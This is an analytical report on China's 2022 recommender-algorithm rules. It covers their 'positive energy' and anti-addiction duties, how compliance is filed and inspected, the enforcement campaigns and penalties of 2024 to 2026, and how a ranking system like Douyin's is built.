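# China's value rules for recommender systems: how they were turned into engineering and whether platforms complied

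## What do China's rules ask of a recommender?

A recommender is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees in a feed, such as short videos on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, or posts on the microblogging site Weibo. Most recommenders use a user's past behavior to estimate how likely that user is to watch, like, share or buy each item. They combine these estimates into one score per item and show the highest-scoring items first. The company behind the app decides what goes into the score. Because advertisers pay for attention, the score has mostly been a prediction of how much attention the user will give an item.

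Since 1 March 2022, China's Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Provisions) have required companies to spread what officials call "positive energy", let users turn off personalised recommendation, and avoid designs that induce addiction. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2024) counts the Provisions among any country's first detailed and binding rules on a common use of artificial intelligence. The Provisions themselves never use the term "artificial intelligence".

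The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, drafted the Provisions and coordinates their enforcement. The industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator co-signed them. The CAC dates from 2014 and has always dealt mainly with online content. Sheehan describes it as "one organization with two nameplates" because it belongs to both the Communist Party's apparatus and the government. Its director also helps to run the Party's propaganda. Zhuang Rongwen (2026), in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article on governing online content, signs as deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, head of the office of the Party's cyberspace commission and head of the CAC.

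### What "positive energy" means

Positive energy (*zheng nengliang*) is the official term for uplifting content in line with the values the Party promotes. The CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), the Chinese original of the Provisions, uses the term once, in Article 6, and does not define it. It uses the related term "mainstream value orientation" twice, also without defining it.

Other texts narrow the meaning a little. Wan Xinrong (2024), in *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径*, a Chinese journal article on steering algorithms with mainstream values, puts the "socialist core values" at the centre of the mainstream orientation. These are an official list of twelve terms, from prosperity and democracy to honesty and friendliness. The list helps only with easy cases. A clip of a firefighter carrying a child out of a burning flat fits any reading of it, but a clip of a nurse complaining about unpaid overtime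 could count as a plea for justice, which is on the list, or as negativity. Companies have to work out such cases from hints, some of which come from state media. Sheehan explains that businesses can see where the Party's attention has gone from prominent coverage of a problem or an industry.

Even China's leadership has found the standard inadequate. In a speech to the Politburo in November 2025, published as *使互联网成为思想引领、道德培育、文化传承的重要阵地*, Xi Jinping (2026) demanded clear and recognisable standards for telling good online content from poor. By then, companies had been required to promote good content for more than three and a half years.

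### The articles that bear on feeds

The Provisions have 35 articles and apply to much more than feeds. Article 2 covers five types of algorithm, including search filters and the systems that dispatch couriers. Quotations are from *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), an English translation by DigiChina, a project at Stanford University.

Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy". Its second paragraph bans them from using recommendation to spread content that other laws prohibit. They must also take measures against "harmful information", a wider class of content that the authorities discourage, though not all of it is illegal.

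Article 11 applies the general duty to particular places. Companies must "vigorously present" content that fits mainstream values on front pages and first screens, in hot search terms, in selected topics and topic lists, and in pop-up windows. Several of these are hot lists, rankings of trending topics that look the same to every user. The article also requires companies to set up a mechanism for manual intervention, so that staff can overrule the software. It sets no quota, so a single approved item at the top of a list would satisfy the wording. It also doesn't mention the personalised stream that a user scrolls through after the first screen, although the list of places in the Chinese text ends with "and so on", which could cover it.

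Article 14 forbids companies to use algorithms to hide information, recommend an item excessively, manipulate topic lists or control hot searches in order to influence public opinion or escape supervision. When an employee moves a story up the hot list by hand, that can be a duty under Article 11 or an offence under Article 14, depending only on the story's content and the purpose of the move.

Article 8 requires companies to regularly assess their models, data and results, and bars them from setting up models that breach law or ethics by, for example, "leading users to addiction or excessive consumption". It does not define addiction or set a threshold in hours, sessions or money. This makes the rule hard for a company to apply if its recommender aims to increase viewing time. Better predictions of what someone wants to watch tend to keep that person watching, so the difference between a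 good recommendation and an addictive one becomes a matter of degree.

A less familiar ban, in Article 10, covers the profile that a recommender keeps of each user. Companies may not record keywords for unlawful or harmful information as a user's interests, or use them as tags for choosing what to recommend. If a user keeps watching clips of a kind that the authorities discourage, the recommender must not add that topic to the user's interests as it normally would.

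Article 12 encourages but does not require companies to limit repetition by removing duplicates and by "scattering" similar items, which means spacing them out so that they do not appear in a row. Both are routine engineering. DigiChina's translation calls the first tactic "content de-weighting", which wrongly suggests giving some kinds of content less weight in the ranking. The Chinese term, 去重 (*qu chong*), is the everyday technical word for removing duplicates, but its second character can also mean "weight", which explains the error. The article also encourages clearer and more explicable ranking rules. None of the three articles on legal liability lists Article 12.

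Article 16 requires companies to tell users clearly that a recommender is at work and to publish its basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. Article 17 requires companies to offer an opt-out but lets them choose between two forms. They can provide an option that does not target the user's individual characteristics or a "convenient option to switch off" the recommendation service. The first keeps the feed but stops using personal data to shape it, while the second could remove the feed. The article does not specify what users should see after opting out or require personalization to be off by default. Users must also be able to select or delete the tags that the recommender uses to describe them.

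Article 18 covers minors. Companies must make it easy for minors to find content that is good for their health and development, including through a special mode. Companies may not push content that could lead minors to imitate dangerous acts, break social norms or pick up bad habits, or use recommendation to draw them into online addiction.

### Three kinds of duty

These articles contain three kinds of requirement, and Article 18 includes all three. The first is to promote certain content to users through the recommender. The second is to offer users choices, in the form of notices, switches and menus that the company adds around the recommender. The third is to avoid certain harms.

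| Kind of duty | Where it stands | What a screen can show | What takes a judgement, or access to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content to promote | Article 6 (first paragraph), Article 11, part of Article 18 | Which items occupy the first screen, the hot lists and the pop-ups | Whether those items carry positive energy, and how many are enough |
| Choices to offer | Articles 16 and 17, the minors' mode in Article 18 | Whether the notice, the switch and the tag menu exist, and how many taps away they are | Whether the switch counts as "convenient", and whether the feed really ignores personal data once it is off |
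| Harms to avoid | Article 6 (second paragraph), Articles 8, 10, 12 and 14, part of Article 18 | Repeated items, and content that is plainly illegal | Whether a model induces addiction or overspending, what the user profile contains, why a hot list changed |

The duties to offer users choices are the easiest to check, because an inspector with a phone can see whether the settings menu contains a switch. The content duties are harder. Anyone can copy down the top ten items of a hot list, but the Provisions give no standard for deciding whether each one is mainstream. Addiction is harder still, because it isn't visible on a screen, and a log of viewing times would not show it without an agreed line between heavy use and induced use.

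Companies are likely to add switches first, because a switch is an easy way to show compliance and a regulator can count switches. The duty that opens the chapter on content, which officials repeat most often, is among the hardest to verify. The fines in the Provisions themselves give companies the same incentive, since they apply to Articles 8, 16 and 17 but not to Articles 6 and 11.

### Where the rules came from

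The demand that recommenders promote certain content is the oldest part of the rules. In September 2017 the website of the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran three articles on consecutive days against recommendation algorithms. As Sheehan recounts, the first complained that vulgar content was spreading because software had replaced editors, the second that readers were sinking into an "information cocoon" (a feed narrowed to what they already like), and the third that such platforms harmed creators. The main target was the news app Toutiao, and regulators acted against it in 2018. Sheehan explains the hostility by pointing out that since 1949 the Party had largely been able to decide which stories the media featured, and could always hold a person responsible for the choice, whereas Toutiao's software chose stories to match each reader's interests, without an editor.

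Xi gave the idea its standard phrasing when he called for steering algorithms with mainstream values to improve the guidance of public opinion. Wan quotes the sentence from a volume of Xi's speeches published in 2020. The sentence did not specify a mechanism, and according to Sheehan, Xi does not appear to take part in writing such rules. Mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers worked out the content, and the drafters of a single regulation may consult more than a hundred experts.

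The CAC made a first attempt in December 2019, when it released rules on the "online information content ecosystem", in force from March 2020. The rules sorted content into three classes and applied them to personalised feeds. Platforms had to actively present positive content, resist negative content and never show illegal content. They also had to use manual intervention to keep hot lists politically desirable. These rules already contained much of Articles 6 and 11. They also mentioned users' right to make selections but did not explain what that meant in practice.

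The opt-out comes from a different source, the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021. That law already required companies that push information or marketing to individuals by automated means to offer either an option not based on personal characteristics or a convenient way to refuse. Article 1 of the Provisions cites it as one of their legal bases. Article 17 repeats the duty for recommenders, requires the service to stop immediately once a user switches it off, and gives users the right to delete tags.

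The CAC published a draft of the Provisions in its own name on 27 August 2021. The final text, published four months later, had four signatories, and its additions reflect their involvement. It added protections for the elderly, a ban on synthetic fake news, and a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic conduct, which Sheehan attributes to the market regulator. It also dropped one protection, the ban in the draft of Article 10 on "discriminatory or biased user tags". DigiChina's summary lists no changes to the articles on positive energy, addiction or the opt-out.

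### Protection or control

Officials justified the rules by citing harm to users and the power of the platforms. On the day the rules took effect, the CAC's WeChat account posted a comment by Zuo Xiaodong, vice-president of the China Information Security Research Institute. Zuo argued that companies can easily abuse customised recommendation, harming personal rights and, in serious cases, national security (quoted in the South China Morning Post, *China's algorithm law takes effect to curb Big Tech's sway*).

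Complaints about recommenders had some basis. An employee of one algorithm-driven app told Sheehan that when monthly users dipped, the team put more sexual content into the feeds, and the numbers went back up. Parts of the Provisions also have no plausible use as propaganda. Article 20, for example, protects workers when an algorithm sets their orders and pay. It goes back to a 2020 magazine exposé on food couriers and the public anger that followed.

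Critics abroad read the text as an instrument for controlling opinion. In *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Bundtzen (2022) argues that users can choose only within the limits of what the Party counts as positive energy. She quotes Graham Webster of Stanford, who calls the rules a potentially "powerful lever" for propaganda and the guidance of opinion. Bundtzen wrongly cites the draft's ban on biased tags as part of the final rules, but her main point follows from the articles taken together. The opt-out changes how a recommender selects from the permitted items, but not which items are permitted. It also doesn't affect the hot lists and pop-ups covered by Article 11, which users see whether or not they have switched personalisation off. Opting out may even give the company more discretion,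 since it must then select items on some other basis, which Article 17 does not specify.

Wan, who favours the policy, also lends support to its critics, writing that it seeks three kinds of power (leadership, management and the power to set the terms of public discourse) and that its purpose goes beyond repairing the damage algorithms do. *持续营造风清气正的网络生态* (2026), an editorial on online content in the Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, is blunter. It describes the contest for online ground as a contest over people's hearts and ideology, and says that governing that content means keeping the initiative in ideological work.

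The Provisions are openly meant to shape opinion, but their drafting history suggests that the protections for users are more than decoration. On Sheehan's account, concern about content came first and formed the core of the rules, while the provisions on user rights and business practices came later, some of them under pressure from outside the state. Controlling content and protecting users can require the same thing of a recommender, as when vulgar clips are also addictive. The two aims conflict when a user would rather not see approved content, which the Provisions give users no right to refuse.

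### The demand since November 2025

Political pressure has grown since the rules took effect. On 28 November 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on governing online content. It holds such sessions every month or two, and CSIS's *At the 23rd collective study session of the CCP Politburo* explains that they can signal which issues the leaders consider important. Wang (2025), a Taiwanese political scientist, notes in *中共第23次集體學習「加強網絡生態治理」之分析* that ministries and lower levels of government then have to study the same topic. Wang interprets this session as raising online security to a matter of regime security.

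The first public account of Xi's speech was a summary by the state news agency. In CSET's translation, *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*, platforms were to shoulder their social responsibility and "consciously become spreaders of positive energy". The full speech, published only a year later on 30 November 2026, has a longer version of that sentence, in which platforms must first put their use of algorithms in order and guard against the abuse of "traffic", the Chinese industry's word for the views and clicks that a platform can direct to an item. Xi also lists induced addiction among the abuses of technology to correct. The speech therefore covers both content to promote and harms to avoid, but it does not mention the user's right to switch personalisation off.

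Yang Dong (2026) discusses what this might mean for a ranking system in *促进网络平台健康规范发展*, an article on regulating platforms that *Qiushi* printed alongside the speech. Yang is dean of the law school at Renmin University in Beijing, and the article is commentary, without the force of law. Yang traces the problem to money. A post that draws traffic brings in advertising, sales and tips, which the platform, the agency and the account share, so the business of making and manipulating traffic keeps returning after each clean-up. Yang proposes that a platform's review and recommendation mechanisms should unite positive energy, high quality and high traffic, so that works of substance and warmth receive more traffic.

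This goes further than Article 11. Reserving the first screen and the top of a hot list for approved material leaves the rest of the feed unchanged, whereas Yang wants the values to guide how traffic is distributed. Companies measure traffic by the second, but positive energy and quality have no unit, and Yang does not propose one. A company gives up nothing by promoting a clip that has positive energy, quality and traffic. But if a worthy clip bores its viewers, the company has to lose traffic, push the clip anyway or get someone to make a better one, and Yang does not say which it should do.

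Yang is more specific about procedure, saying that the largest platforms should carry heavier duties on content and algorithmic transparency than small ones. Yang also says their rules for recommending, dispatching and pricing should be clear enough for users and workers to understand and appeal against.

On 5 December 2026 the Qiushi website's *健全网络生态治理长效机制* (2026) called for embedding mainstream values in recommendation and distribution so that the pursuit of traffic does not erode them. The commentary describes the general trend online as good, but says that some platforms and accounts still chase clicks and stir up hostility while good content gets squeezed out, and that recommendation still reinforces information cocoons. Zhuang, whose agency has enforced the Provisions since they took effect, also concedes that some platforms put traffic before responsibility and that the CAC has not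 yet fully corrected this.

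## How is compliance checked, and what has been punished?

A feed is harder to check than a newspaper because two people who open the same app see different items, and the company can change its recommender overnight. The Provisions therefore rely mostly on companies to describe their algorithms to the CAC, assess themselves, keep logs and cooperate with inspectors. But the best-known penalties of recent years concern hot lists, which anyone with a phone can read.

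### What companies have to file

Companies must register a recommender with the CAC, a step called algorithm filing, only if the service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" (DigiChina's translation). The Provisions define neither phrase, but any large video or news feed seems to qualify, since people form opinions there and can rally others.

Under Articles 24 to 26, a company must enter its name, the form of the service, the field of application and the type of algorithm in an online filing system within ten working days of starting the service. It also submits a self-assessment report on the algorithm and the text it proposes to make public. The national or provincial office of the CAC then has thirty working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry if the documents are complete, or to refuse and explain why. The company must display the number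 prominently in its app, with a link to the published text, and report any change to the filed details within ten working days.

Under these articles, the only test is whether the documents are complete, but practice seems to be stricter. *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a guide for companies by Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao, says that they must submit a detailed report on their security responsibilities before launch, along with their internal rules on self-assessment, monitoring and emergencies, and that the regulator reviews these documents. This review still covers how the company manages its algorithms, and may reveal little about what the feed shows.

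The CAC had published 303 filings by the end of 2023, according to Zhang Nan, Yan Tao and Zhang Teng (2024) in *如何实现“黑箱”下的算法治理？*, a study of how to supervise recommenders without examining their inner workings. Yan works for the CAC's office in Shanxi province, so the doubts about filing come partly from inside the regulator. The three researchers doubt that officials can tell from a company's code whether its recommender works as described. They add that officials cannot keep up as companies adjust the code to follow users' tastes and the news, and that a regulator cannot recreate the huge population of users whose behaviour shapes what a recommender does. The first doubt assumes that companies hand over their code, but Article 24 does not list code among the things to file. Without it, officials have only the company's description to go on.

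### What a published entry tells an outsider

Youku, Alibaba's video site, reproduces five of its entries in a public notice, *优酷算法推荐服务公示*. They cover search, personalised recommendation, content safety, rankings and an assistant that helps people find films. The entry for the personalised recommender contains the following.

| Field | What Youku discloses |
|---|---|
| Type | Personalised push |
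| Filing number | 网信算备110108381509702220011号 |
| Basic principle | Youku collects gender, age, region, viewing records and search records, and a model predicts what groups of users prefer |
| Mechanism | The system matches items to those preferences, puts them in order, adjusts to browsing in real time and scatters similar items |
| Where it operates | Sections such as "guess what you're following" and the videos around the player |
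| Purpose | To show users audiovisual content |

The purpose stated in Youku's entry would fit any video site. The rest of the entry lists the personal data Youku uses, states that it spaces out similar items, and explains where in the menus to manage personalisation. The entry does not give the recommender's objective, the quantity it is built to maximise, so readers can't tell whether Youku predicts clicks, minutes watched or subscriptions. It also omits the value weights, which set how much each predicted action counts. None of the five entries mentions positive energy or mainstream values.

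The entry on rankings is more concrete. Youku counts the previous calendar day's searches for each term and displays the top thirty in order, with separate lists for films, television series and animation. The procedure as described has no step for staff to add or remove a term, although Article 11 requires a mechanism for doing so. An outsider can't tell whether Youku leaves the count alone or the entry omits the intervention.

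Youku discloses more about the content it blocks. Its content-safety entry lists banned categories, including obscenity, gambling and "feudal superstition", and says that software decides the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to human reviewers. The notice describes a system for avoiding harms but none for promoting values. The Provisions may well permit this, because Article 16 requires only an outline.

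### The fine and the stronger measures

The Provisions set a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). According to the Chinese original, it applies to violations of Articles 7, 8, 10, 14, 16, 17, 22, 24 and 26 and the first paragraph of Article 9. A company can therefore be fined for using an addictive model, manipulating a hot list, or failing to provide an opt-out or make a required filing. Violations of Articles 6 and 11, which contain the positive-energy duty, and Article 18, on minors, fall under Article 32. That article sets no penalty of its own and refers the authorities to other laws and rules.

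Even where the fine applies, the regulator first issues a warning or public criticism and orders the company to fix the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator suspends updates to the service and imposes the fine. The suspension probably hurts the company far more than the fine, since a news feed that cannot publish anything new soon loses its readers.

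The maximum fine looks even smaller relative to the size of the platforms. *Growing Challenges of Internet Platforms Spur Calls for Reform* (Guan, Sun and Bao, 2025) reports that in mid-2024 Douyin had 700 million monthly users and Kuaishou had 400 million, and that the two together accounted for nearly 70% of the time people spent on short video. Even if Douyin earned only one yuan a year from each user, the maximum fine would be one seven-thousandth of its annual revenue.

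The cap in Article 31 applies only where no law or administrative regulation already sets a penalty. The Personal Information Protection Law contains much the same opt-out duty as the Provisions, and in grave cases it allows much larger fines, of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. That law contains no comparable duty to promote positive energy.

Besides fining a company, regulators can summon its managers for a formal talk, order it to punish the staff responsible, or use other laws to close a site or revoke a business licence. Article 33 mentions closure and revocation only because they lead the CAC to cancel a company's filing. The Provisions do not mention removal from app stores, so regulators need another legal basis for that.

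### The campaign of November 2024

The CAC does much of its enforcement through campaigns, which are time-limited drives usually named Qinglang ("clear and bright"). The campaign on platform algorithms began with a notice dated 12 November 2024 from the four agencies that had signed the Provisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance* dates the public announcement to 24 November.

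Cai lists five main targets:

- recommendations so alike that they create information cocoons;
- manipulation of hot lists to hype topics;
- the pursuit of profit at the expense of gig workers;
- the use of personal data to charge some customers more than others;
- a lack of "upward and good" services, to the detriment of users.

The last of these echoes Article 6, which calls for algorithms to develop "upwards and in the direction of good". Press reports emphasized different targets. *Chinese authorities tackle algorithmic exploitation of delivery workers* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, led with couriers, while Lim's *Beijing's internet censors have a new target* (2024) led with echo chambers.

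According to Lim, companies had until the end of 2024 to inspect themselves, officials would evaluate the results in January, and any further corrections were due by 14 February 2025. TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024) reports that the CAC also opened a mailbox for public complaints until the same date.

For the self-inspection, companies used an official checklist that made several vague articles more exact. Article 17 asks for a "convenient" way to switch recommendation off. According to Cai's summary of the checklist, switching off must take effect at once and leave the app usable, and the company may not keep showing pop-ups that ask the user to switch it back on. Users must be able to skip the screen where they choose their interests, and to see and manage the interest tags the recommender uses. When a user taps "not interested",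 the platform should show less content of that kind.

The checklist also turned the advice in Article 12 into an obligation. Platforms must remove duplicates and spread out similar items to counter information cocoons, and report how well this works. For hot lists, they must publish the main factors behind the ranking, with examples, and log the time, each topic's position and the data behind its popularity score. An inspector could use those logs to reconstruct why a topic rose or fell.

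The checklist is weaker on addiction. Platforms must build a mechanism to prevent it and summarise the results for inspectors. Cai takes this to mean that the mechanism must be visible and open to assessment, and he advises companies to keep full documentation. But the items he describes set no threshold for overuse and no measure of positive energy, so a company could complete its self-inspection without learning whether its feed had improved on either.

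Officials have published little about the results, and what they have published is mixed. In March 2025, a month after the final deadline, local authorities told twelve platforms and websites in Shanghai, including some short-video services, to fix faults found in a special inspection. MLex's *12 platforms, websites in Shanghai urged to fix algorithm flaws following inspections* (2025) mentions incomplete management of user tags, undisclosed principles for trending lists and too little support for high-quality content. The first two are among the clearest items on the checklist, and a careful self-inspection should have caught them.

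The evidence for the national result is a timeline attached to Caixin Global's *China’s Online Content Crackdown Hits ByteDance and Alibaba Units* (2025). According to the timeline, the CAC reported progress by 22 May 2025 but found that some features did not work and that platforms still recommended low-quality content. An AI system wrote the timeline, and the summary printed above it misdates the September 2025 penalties to 2024, so the May entry needs some caution, though it is consistent with what the Shanghai inspectors found.

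### The hot-list penalties of September 2025

In September 2025 the CAC acted against five platforms in thirteen days, each time over a hot list. The first was Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app known abroad as RedNote (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China issued preliminary findings following investigation into Xiaohongshu platform*). It then acted against Weibo and Kuaishou (Li, 2025, *Cyberspace body criticizes platforms for harming online environment*) and Toutiao, the news app from the 2017 dispute (Jiang, 2025, *China's cyberspace regulator penalizes Toutiao for presenting 'harmful information'*). The last was UC, Alibaba's browser (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued order against UC platform over harmful content*).

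| Date | Platform | What the CAC objected to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September | Xiaohongshu | Celebrity updates and trivia, often in prominent positions on the hot list | Digital Policy Alert |
| 20 September | Weibo | Too much celebrity content at the top of the trending list | Li |
| 20 September | Kuaishou | Celebrity gossip and trivia on the trending list | Li |
| 23 September | Toutiao | "Harmful information" on the main list, with related topics pinned to the top of pages | Jiang |
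| 23 September | UC | Terms about sensitive cases, online abuse and breaches of minors' privacy on hot lists | Digital Policy Alert |

Reuters' *China fines Kuaishou, Weibo over content violations* (2025) lists summonses, warnings and orders to correct the problem by a deadline, but no fines, despite its headline. At Xiaohongshu, the CAC also demanded punishment for "responsible individuals". It gave no details, according to Dawn's *China says imposed punishment on popular social media app Xiaohongshu over content*, so outsiders cannot tell whether, for example, a manager lost a bonus or a job.

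Celebrity gossip is legal, so in the first three cases the CAC was enforcing something close to Article 11, the duty to put mainstream content in prominent places. For Xiaohongshu and UC, though, Digital Policy Alert lists the legal basis as the older rules on the content ecosystem, in force since 2020. This fits the design of Article 32, which refers breaches of Article 11 to other rules. The CAC objected to trivia at the top of the lists, which anyone could see, so it did not have to say how much positive energy would have been enough.

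Celebrities will often top a list that ranks topics by popularity, so some of the offending lists may have accurately shown what was popular. Platforms can satisfy the regulator by changing the ranking. In its reply, Weibo promised to upgrade its algorithms and to highlight topics of public value over celebrity trivia (China Daily, 2025). Kuaishou promised more varied topics. As reported, neither promise included a number that outsiders could use to check whether it was kept.

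We can learn little from the September cases about personalised feeds, where most of the recommending happens. The next round of penalties on short video concerned another subject, the labelling of clips. In July 2026 the CAC told local offices to summon some smaller platforms over it, as Cui Shuang (2026) reports in *短视频内容标注不规范？*.

### The negative list of 2026

In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices that platforms may not use in food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping, travel and ticketing. On 3 February it held a meeting to advance the trial, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China deployed trial implementation of negative list of algorithms*. Local offices then had the large platforms inspect and correct themselves, as in 2024.

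The CAC announced the first results on 8 May. Companies had introduced 63 "optimization measures", according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). Several platforms promised not to assign orders based on a courier's or driver's gender, age or record of accepting orders. Platforms also promised not to charge customers different prices for the same product on the same terms based on their browsing history, spending record or willingness to pay. Platforms had already made delivery windows more flexible and largely stopped fining couriers for lateness. MLex's *Meituan, Didi, Alibaba platforms revamp algorithms under CAC campaign* (2026) names thirteen companies and services behind the measures, which is fewer than five measures each on average. Douyin is one of them, presumably for its shopping business, since the list does not cover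 video feeds.

The CAC admitted that some platforms had corrected only selected problems and that some would not make changes until their competitors did. Their worry is understandable, since a delivery app that gives its couriers more time may lose customers to one that does not. Similarly, a platform whose feed shows worthier but less entertaining clips could lose viewing time to its competitors.

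#### Are bans easier to verify?

A single case can be enough to prove that a platform broke a ban. If a travel site shows two customers different prices for the same hotel room at the same moment and under the same conditions, it would need to explain the difference. A duty to promote content is harder to check, because no single clip can prove that a feed contains too little "positive energy".

But a rule can be checked only if its wording specifies something an inspector can observe, and this matters more than whether it forbids or requires something. A ban on assigning orders by age is precise, yet a courier sees only his or her own orders, and an outsider would need records from many couriers to detect a pattern. Article 8's ban on addictive models is among the hardest parts of the Provisions to verify. A duty to promote content would be easy to check if it came with a quota, such as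 three approved topics in every top ten.

In June 2026, a state television reporter tested whether twelve platforms made uploaders choose one of six compulsory labels before posting a video. Ten did, but JD.com and Baidu did not, according to CCTV News (2026) in *六类标注必选其一*. This was easy to check because it required no access to the platforms' code.

#### A list for micro-dramas

The CAC does not appear to have announced a negative list for short-video feeds in general, but the broadcasting regulator has issued one for micro-dramas, which are serials with very short episodes. The regulator's draft rules of June 2026, which National Business Daily (2026) reprints in *微短剧播出单位不得使用诱导用户沉迷、过度消费等的算法模型*, repeat the ban on models that induce addiction or overspending. Two more specific notices followed in November, one on prominent positions in the apps and one containing the negative list.

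The first notice sorts micro-dramas into four grades, as Yang Liang (2026) explains in *广电连发微短剧算法管理提示*. Grade A dramas combine cultural depth, artistic quality and social value, and grade B dramas have a positive orientation and fairly good production. Only these two grades may enter the pool for first screens, top recommendations and rankings. Grade C dramas contain nothing objectionable but have too little social value, so they may spread naturally but in principle should not appear in recommended positions. Grade D dramas may not go online at all. At a meeting on 1 December, the regulator added that recommenders must not favour or give extra weight to stock genres such as domineering bosses, rebirth and time travel.

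Grades make a duty to promote much easier to check. If a drama has a C, someone has already decided that it lacks social value, so an inspector who finds it on a first screen has found a breach and need not argue about values. This lets inspectors work quickly, but any mistakes in the grading carry over into their results.

One app first responded to the December meeting by removing labels such as "domineering boss" and "rebirth" from its search menu, according to *低俗短剧下架算法也需调整* (Guangming Online, 2026). The commentary warns that renaming old genres will change little unless platforms also adjust the algorithms behind them. Although users can see that a label is gone, only the company and perhaps an inspector can confirm that the algorithm no longer gives the genre extra weight.

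### Measuring a feed from outside

Most figures on compliance come from the authorities or the companies. The CAC announced the 63 measures after the companies had inspected themselves. Guangming Online reports that platforms took down 195,000 harmful or vulgar micro-dramas in 2026. Outsiders cannot check that number once the dramas are gone. The public can count the published filings but cannot read the self-assessment reports behind them or the logs behind the hot lists, and Article 29 requires inspectors to keep commercial secrets confidential.

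Officials have started to ask for better records. Antitrust guidelines of February 2026 encourage platforms to keep complete audit records when they correct an algorithm, according to CCTV News (2026) in *算法要透明，平台要尽责*. Yicai (2026) reports in *七部门：推动平台算法透明化* that seven departments published a plan in June for 2026 to 2028 that includes more transparent algorithms. The Internet Society of China's industry standard for managing recommenders, *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范*, has been in force since December 2025. Better audit records would mainly help inspectors, unless companies had to publish them.

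Zhang Nan and colleagues propose auditing recommenders without the company's cooperation. They ran a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers operate artificial accounts and record what the recommender shows them. They bought seven new phone numbers and opened seven accounts on each of four leading apps, two for news, which they call J and T, and two for short videos, which they call D and K. On each app, they used five accounts to like, save or comment on items matching an assigned interest, such as food, history or military affairs, and only browsed with the other two.

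Each account logged in ten times between 21 and 26 February 2022 and viewed thirty items per session, for a total of 8,400. The researchers sorted these by subject. On J, the account with the military interest received 3 military items out of 30 in its first session and 29 in its ninth. The accounts that only browsed kept receiving a fairly steady mix. T based its recommendations on the phone, regardless of which account was logged in, so an inspector who tested several accounts on one phone would get a misleading result.

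The paper concludes that differences between recommenders can be measured from outside, and its results support this, but its claim about information cocoons is less well supported. It reports that by the last three sessions, items matching a user's narrow interest made up more than 90% of what J and D showed, against about 60% on K. But its table for J gives an average of about 80% across the five accounts, and 57% for the account interested in celebrities. The assigned interests also seem to have differed on the video apps, where the results cover sport and "beautiful women", neither of which is among the five interests the paper lists as assigned.

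The experiment ended three days before the Provisions took effect, so it cannot show whether anyone complied with them. It had no category for positive energy and did not test the opt-out. At best it provides a small baseline and a method. The authors suggest that regulators obtain large numbers of phone lines from telecom operators and run a permanent pool of artificial accounts, some with personalisation on and some with it off. Comparing the two groups would show whether opting out changes the feed. In 2024 they wrote that regulators still had no effective way to check this.

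Inspectors could also use such a pool to check whether a minors' mode shows suitable content, or whether a platform pushes harmful clips to users who never looked for them. To measure positive energy content, they would still need an agreed way to classify each item. A low count might mean that the platform gives such clips little weight, or that it has few that match the account's interests.

The paper also proposes using the accounts for political supervision, to see which users receive which controversies and to look for outside interference in sensitive debates. Under this proposal, the authorities would step in where necessary and have the platform change what it recommends.

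## Where can a legal value enter a ranking system?

When officials tell a platform to recommend more positive content, an engineer has to decide which part of the software to change. State media have started to offer suggestions. In November 2026 People's Daily Online (2026) published *人民网三评“字节时间”之争*, three commentaries on the "ByteDance time" dispute (ByteDance owns Douyin) over how much of people's waking hours the largest platforms take up. The commentaries call for giving mainstream content a stable, predictable weight in distribution and public information a guaranteed place in the feed, but they describe such changes as superficial. They attribute the problem to the weights themselves, because a platform that mainly pursues viewing time and interaction will favour clips that stir strong emotions. They argue that changing one cell of the weight table works better than issuing ten appeals.

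Guaranteeing content a place and changing a ranking weight act at different points in a recommender, which affects what viewers see and what the platform gives up.

### From upload to screen

The main public description of Douyin's recommender comes from Douyin itself. On 30 March 2025 its president, Han Shangyou, announced the Douyin Safety and Trust Center, a website that explains how the recommender works and how the company polices content. The app then had more than 600 million daily users (Feng, *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*). TechNode points out that the launch followed the CAC's campaign on algorithms.

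Chinese recommender systems work in much the same stages as those elsewhere. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes large Western platforms, drawing on company posts, employees' papers, press investigations and leaks. It reports that most of them remove unwanted items, pick candidates for each user, score those candidates and then adjust their order.

**Safety review.** Software checks every clip on Douyin before publication, and people check some of them. ganhuoku.cn (2025) describes three rounds of review, with checks becoming more frequent and stricter as a clip gains viewers. In *抖音凭什么管好算法？*, an interview by Chen Yuli (2026) for the business site Huxiu, a Douyin employee under the pseudonym Liu Xiao says the platform gets nearly 100 million new videos a day. Reviewers look for illegal content, content that offends public morals, and breaches of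 Douyin's own rules, such as copying other people's videos. They can take a clip down, act against the account or limit the clip's reach, so review can also affect the ranking of clips that stay online.

**Candidate selection.** Scoring every remaining video for every user would take too much computing, so a model that needs less computing first picks a shortlist. Thorburn and colleagues put the shortlist at around 500 items on a large platform. Douyin uses a "two-tower" model for this. One neural network turns what Douyin knows about the user into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each video. The system then keeps the videos whose numbers are closest to the user's. Huanqiu (2026) reports in *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序* that an interactive demonstration Douyin released in early 2026 also includes an "interest clock", which shifts the selection with the time of day.

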